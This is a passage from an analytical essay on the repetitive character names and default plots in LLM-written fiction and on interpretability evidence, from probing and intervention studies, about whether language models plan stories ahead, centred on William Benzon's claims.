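Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, found the same pattern in four languages. They generated 44,782 stories with 20 models, under several conditions. When they did not restrict names, a model typically gave its most common name to between 21% and 23% of its characters, and Elara was one of the two most common names in every language. In French, the most common name was Leo, which is popular in France, but the models gave it to 16.6% of their characters, compared with 0.7% of babies in the French register.

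The researchers also gave each model a list of its twenty most common names and told it not to use them. The top name's share fell to 8%, but many models began repeating other names instead. Gemma, one of Google's models, began calling characters Hemlock. So removing Elara from the training data probably wouldn't have given Benzon twenty different heroines.

### Other models have other defaults

If a default story were an abstraction over all stories, it should not change much between models trained on similar text. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, found a default story that differs considerably from Benzon's. They gave gpt-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". They generated 50 stories for each of 236 nationalities, or 11,800 in all, and another 50 with no nationality specified.

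In the usual plot, the hero lives in a small town or returns to it from the big city. The town has lost touch with its traditions, or a developer threatens it, and the hero saves it by organising a festival or other community event. The national details mostly don't affect the plot. Twenty of the 50 Norwegian stories are titled "The Whispering Pines", and 23 of the 50 American titles begin with "The Last Train". Rettberg and Wigers point out that the best-known Norwegian folk tales have almost the opposite plot. The hero of those tales, Askeladden, leaves home, wins a princess and half a kingdom, and never thinks of going back.

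They compare the American stories, most of which include a return to a small town, to Hallmark's television films, which are famous for this plot. A *New York Times* analysis of 424 Hallmark films found that the heroine returns to her home town in 40% of them.

Rettberg closely read the stories from four countries and sampled many others, so the finding for all 236 nationalities is based partly on samples and word counts. The prompt may also have encouraged the plot, since naming a nationality could suggest heritage and tradition. Rettberg and Wigers say the prompt may have caused the similarity. They had seen that one word could make a large difference, because in early tests without "potential" in the prompt, the model often summarised existing novels.

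| Study | Model | Prompt | Stories | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzon, early 2023 | ChatGPT | "Tell me a story" | 30 to 100 | Jack, a beanstalk and a giant; no exact count |
| Benzon, October 2023 | ChatGPT | "story" | 20 | An explorer who brings a benefit home, in 19 |
| Rettberg and Wigers | gpt-4o-mini | "Write a 1500 word potential … story" | 11,800 | A small town that returns to its traditions |
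| Hamilton and Mimno | Four models of 2026 | "Tell me a story" and four similar prompts | 20,000 | A lighthouse, in 51.2% |

ChatGPT's default changed within about seven months, from Jack to the explorers. Benzon had changed the prompt and OpenAI had changed the model, so either change could be the cause. In both cases, the story was "prototypical" only of one version of a model with one prompt. The large studies suggest that he was right to expect a strong default, even if its content varies.

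### Are people any more varied?

Benzon had no human stories to compare with his twenty from ChatGPT. *Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) includes some. It begins with a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. GPT-4 wrote 100 other endings, and none resembled Kafka's. The policeman tells the man to take the second left in 50 of them, and 16 mention a bakery.

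They then took 100 human stories and plot summaries and had GPT-4 and Llama 3 write stories from the same openings. They scored each passage by having a model continue the story 20 times from each of several earlier points and counting how often a similar plot element appeared. Elements from the models' stories often reappeared, even when a different model wrote the continuations, while elements from the human stories rarely did.

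This shows that the models repeat plots as well as names. But the score measures only how often a model would produce a plot element, so a cliché that people often use would count as original if models rarely produced it. Testing whether people repeat plots less than models do would have required many human endings to the same story.

A dispute about a broader study involves the same problem. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and reported strikingly similar replies, both within and across models. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared it to a river and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that replies to the same request will always be somewhat alike. Between 20% and 32% of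 the pairs they examined passed the original study's similarity threshold despite expressing different ideas. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained, but Schaeffer's team could not tell how unusual it was without human replies for comparison.

Benzon's study lacks a comparison with people, which would be easy to make by asking a few hundred of them to respond to the word "story" and counting how many tell one about someone who goes exploring. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because different people draw on different lives and Benzon prompted a single model twenty times. A closer match would be one person who told a story on twenty occasions and forgot each one before the next.

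## Does the model represent a plot above the level of single words?

Benzon believed that something larger than the sentence organised ChatGPT's stories. Between January and March 2023 he described it in four different ways.

### From a grammar to nested probabilities

In January Benzon compared the neural network to a computer's processor, sentence syntax to a programming language, and a story grammar to a word processor written in that language. He had some evidence about syntax from a 2020 study, in which Christopher Manning and colleagues found that the internal states of BERT, an earlier language model, contain much of the structure that linguists draw in sentence diagrams. Benzon argued that plots need a separate explanation, because rules of syntax can't specify that a dragon should appear in the second paragraph.

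Within weeks, Benzon replaced the grammar with the story trajectory, a path through the model's activation space. Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a text, and unlike the weights, they differ from one token to the next. The path runs through five regions, one for each story segment, but Benzon added that no fixed region corresponds to the Donné. Almost any situation can open a story, and it counts as the Donné only because of what follows. This is a sensible account of stories, but it makes the trajectory hard to look for inside a model.

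*The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word* (19 February 2023) recasts the trajectory as a valley in an "attractor landscape". An attractor is a state that a changing system tends to settle into. In this account, ChatGPT enters the valley when it begins a story and leaves when the story ends, and recipes and computer code have their own valleys. This would explain why random word choices rarely derail a story, since a path can wander a little without leaving the valley. Benzon had no measurements of such a valley, and admitted that the language of complex dynamics was foreign to him.

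By March he was writing about probabilities. In the abstract he posted under *This is the 4th time I've gotten Jack and his beanstalk*, the probabilities of the next token are nested by whole story, segment and sentence. One way to write this, with k for the kind of story and s for the current segment, is:

P(next token | text) = Σ P(k, s | text) × P(next token | k, s, text)

The sum runs over every combination of story and segment. "Dragon" might be likely in the Disturb segment of a fairy tale and unlikely anywhere in a story about an airline pilot. The formula is the clearest version of the claim, but it is a general law of probability, so it would hold whether a model works out k and s internally or reaches the same probabilities some other way.

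### The dispute with Wolfram

The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who had written a popular explanation of ChatGPT, said in a video that it writes each word without "a global plan about what's going to happen". Benzon accepted most of Wolfram's account but disagreed on this point. He thought a story trajectory looked like a global plan, though a loose one that sets conditions for the story without fixing its sentences. He compared it to improvising a jazz solo on "A Night in Tunisia". He doesn't know in advance which notes he will play, but he knows how many choruses he has, and that affects which notes he chooses.

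Benzon also pointed to Wolfram's own remark that ChatGPT uses every weight for each token, which looked "global" to him. But that calculation covers the whole network, while Wolfram was talking about the whole story. ChatGPT uses every weight whatever it writes, including text with no plot, such as a shopping list.

Benzon also posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, where several readers objected that ChatGPT has nowhere to keep a plan. They argued that ChatGPT, unlike a jazz musician who has thoughts besides the notes already played, has only the text so far and must work everything out from it again for each token. One reader proposed a thought experiment in which someone asks ChatGPT to think of a number between 1 and 100 and say only "Ready", then asks yes-or-no questions about it. The reader believed that ChatGPT would not have chosen a number when it said "Ready", and that different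 questions could lead to different numbers. The ending of a story might be undecided in the same way.

On 21 February Benzon agreed that ChatGPT only predicts the next token, but argued that the plan is "smeared" over the weights and that ChatGPT reassembles it for every prediction. This confuses general knowledge of how stories go with a plan for a particular story. The weights are the same for every story, so they can hold the general knowledge, but a plan for Aurora's story would have to be in the activations.

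Both sides were also partly wrong about the model starting again at each token. In a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, attention heads draw on the activations at earlier tokens. Those activations never depend on later text, so the program can store and reuse them. If the model computes something about the ending at "Once upon a time", that intermediate result is still available hundreds of tokens later, along with the words. The critics were right that the activations contain no hidden choice, because the text and the weights completely determine them.

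Another reader asked what would happen if a person wrote the first half of a typical ChatGPT story. ChatGPT would presumably finish it in the usual way, although it could not have planned the beginning. Benzon tried something like this on Language Log in March. He wrote an opening in which a woman named Jane goes to her office and discusses a merger with a client, Mr Belknap. ChatGPT added a disturbance to this opening by having Belknap warn Jane that she was in danger and then reveal that he worked for the FBI. It could do this by reassembling a plan at each token, just as a person could finish somebody else's story. The objection therefore doesn't refute Benzon's revised view, but it does count against his earlier statement that the whole trajectory is "in place" when the story begins.

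On Language Log, Chester Draws said that the structure comes from the human stories in the training data. Benzon replied "Ultimately, yes", but he was asking how ChatGPT produces that structure. Draws then offered an example in Benzon's favour. When asked for the virtues of Mao Zedong, ChatGPT began a numbered list, and Draws thought it would not have written "1" unless it "knew" that more items were coming. However, once "1" is in the text, a "2" is likely whether or not the model had computed anything about a second virtue, which weakens the example.

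A commenter called DJL attributed the structure to the layers around the language model in a chatbot, such as templates, filters and fine-tuning on human ratings. DJL said the language model alone would respond to "tell me a story" with a single word, probably "that". When Benzon asked for evidence that these layers write stories, DJL conceded that the language model generates the text but maintained that the layers direct it. Fine-tuning probably has a large influence on which stories ChatGPT tells, but it works by changing the model's weights, so it can't supply a plot from outside the model. Hidden instructions in the prompt could steer the story, but the model would still have to turn those instructions into a story.

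### How single words can follow a whole story

The chain rule, which makes the probability of a text the product of its next-token probabilities, also works in reverse. Imagine a list of every possible story, with a probability for each. Let S(x) be the total probability of all the stories that begin with the words x. The probability that w comes next is then:

P(w | x) = S(x followed by w) / S(x)

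Multiplying these fractions from the first word to the last cancels everything except the probability of the complete story. A writer who chooses one word at a time by this rule therefore produces each story exactly as often as someone who draws a finished story from the list and reads it aloud. Nobody could tell from the stories which method produced them. So ChatGPT could have a plan even though, as Wolfram observed, it writes word by word, but Benzon's well-formed stories aren't enough to show that it does.

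A toy case with invented numbers shows how much an opening can do. Suppose 60% of a model's stories are fairy tales and 40% are realistic. "Once upon a time" opens half of the fairy tales and 1% of the realistic stories. After those four words, the probability of a fairy tale is:

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.01) = 0.300 / 0.304 ≈ 0.99

Suppose that 95% of fairy tales and 50% of realistic stories end happily, whatever their first words. Before the story starts, the probability of a happy ending is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. After "Once upon a time" it is about 0.94. The opening makes a sad ending much less likely, even though the calculation includes no stored plan.

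Benzon believed the opposite, that ChatGPT first invokes a "story telling procedure", which then produces the phrase. His reason was that some of its stories begin differently. The toy case is compatible with both views, but it leaves out how a model arrives at its probabilities. The best argument for Benzon's claim is probably that no model can store a list of every possible story, so it has to approximate S(x), and keeping track of the plot might be an efficient way to do so.

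### Singers of tales

Human performers can also compose one line at a time and still follow a plot. In the 1930s Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded epic singers in Yugoslavia who performed songs of thousands of lines without a fixed text. The singers built their lines from formulas (stock phrases that fit the metre) and their plots from themes (stock episodes such as the arming of a hero). In *The Singer of Tales* (1960), Lord describes how Avdo Međedović listened to a song he hadn't known and then sang his own version, which was nearly three times as long.

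Benzon reasonably asks whether a language model resembles such a singer. Neither can go back and revise, and both rely heavily on stock phrases. Formula, theme and song also correspond roughly to Benzon's levels of sentence, segment and story. But if a listener interrupted Međedović to ask how the song ends, he would report something he already knew. ChatGPT would also answer, but its answer would be newly generated text, which, as in the number game, might settle the ending instead of revealing one already chosen.

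### Looking inside other models

Outside researchers can't examine the ChatGPT of 2023, so the evidence comes from other models. In decoding, researchers train a small program called a probe to predict later text from earlier activations. In intervention, they change the activations and see whether the later text changes. Decoding alone is weaker evidence of a plan, because activations can contain information that the model never uses.

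The best-known example of planning comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of this second line, the researchers found features (patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, both the rhyme word and the words leading up to it changed. In 25 other poems, they injected either "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time.

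This is planning in a fairly strong sense, but only one line ahead. The team found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. For the others, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned or their tools had missed the planning.

Other models seem to plan less. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) decoded information about the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in models from three families. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme 67% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but at most 7% of the time in the 13 other models. Those models mostly relied on the rhyme word in the first line, which they can access through attention when they need it. In ordinary prose, probes for the exact word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

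Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. They say a model plans if it represents a later word, and that representation both causes the word to appear and shapes the text in between so that the word fits. They intervened on Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The largest met this standard over a very short distance, writing "an" instead of "a" because it was planning to write "accountant". In couplets, the interventions could push the larger models towards a new rhyme, but the models did little to make the preceding words lead up to it.

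A story could meet the same standard if an early detail prepared for a later event. Aurora's singing voice looks like such a detail, but ChatGPT may have introduced it without planning a use for it, then used it once it was in the text. The late appearance of the robot's language abilities in the second XP-708-DQ story looks more like improvisation. Only an intervention could show whether ChatGPT planned these details or improvised them.

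Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) claimed in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* that models plan at least part of a response in advance, including general features such as its length. In their story task, a model read the first sentence of a story and added one sentence that introduced an animal. Probes predicted the animal from the activations at the end of the prompt much better than chance. Because the model added only one sentence, any planning in this task reached no further than that. The team also did not alter the activations to test whether the model used the information they decoded.

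Hanna and Ameisen repeated the task and swapped those activations for ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The other animal appeared less than 10% of the time in every model they tested, and the original animal usually stayed. The rest of the prompt still favoured the original, so the test doesn't rule out a plan held elsewhere, but it gives little support to the idea that the model had chosen the animal at that point.

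How far ahead information reaches also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that it faded quickly when models produced strings from a formal grammar, but lasted much longer in a path-finding task. The models also encoded correct paths that they did not take. The study decoded this information without intervening on the models, but the result suggests that a model's state can hold several possible continuations at once. Such a plan would be closer to Benzon's loose conditions than to a fixed outline.

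The closest test of Benzon's claim is *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had four models write 500 stories each in response to "Write a long story". Another model marked the main events, about 12 per story, and labelled each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. The researchers then tested whether probes could predict the labels of coming events from the activations at the end of each event.

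For at least the next four events, the probes beat a baseline that used only the frequency of each label. But an opening can make some later events likely without any plan, as in the toy case, so Jung and colleagues also trained predictors on the text alone. The activations clearly beat these predictors only for the next event. In OLMo, one of the four models, the average precision for that event (where 1 is perfect) was 0.47 with label frequencies, 0.61 with the better of the two main text predictors, and 0.70 with the activations.

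They also pushed OLMo's activations in the direction associated with a coming social event, which raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points. Pushing the other way lowered it by 24 points. The same method failed in Gemma, even though its coming events were the easiest to decode. Because the push continued throughout the story, the result doesn't show that OLMo normally uses this information to choose its next event.

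This supports a modest version of Benzon's claim, since the activations contain information about events as well as words. It doesn't show that the trajectory is complete from the first sentence. A better text-based predictor might also predict even the next event as well as the activations do. The three labels are much coarser than a plot. A dragon's arrival and its defeat get the same label because both change the outside world, so a probe could predict that label without distinguishing Disturb from Enact.

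### Benzon's view in 2026

Benzon returned to the subject in *From grokking to a mature science of and an engineering discipline* (2026), a blog post based on a conversation with Claude. Claude wrote most of the text, and Benzon's part appears to be a few short prompts. He writes in them that the mix of likely tokens changes from one paragraph to the next, because a new topic needs new words, and that a model has to learn this at several levels. He also thinks a quantitative theory should eventually let engineers predict roughly how a new language model will behave, as car makers can with a new car. He expects the hardest part to be understanding the semantic structure of texts. He has kept the idea of levels, but doesn't mention a global plan in these prompts.

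Claude makes the stronger claims in the post. It treats the Aurora experiments as evidence of nested probabilities, and calls ChatGPT's refusal to write about a colorless green idea "a precise measurement of the boundary of the attractor basin". But three years earlier, Benzon had posted a story ChatGPT wrote about a colorless green idea.
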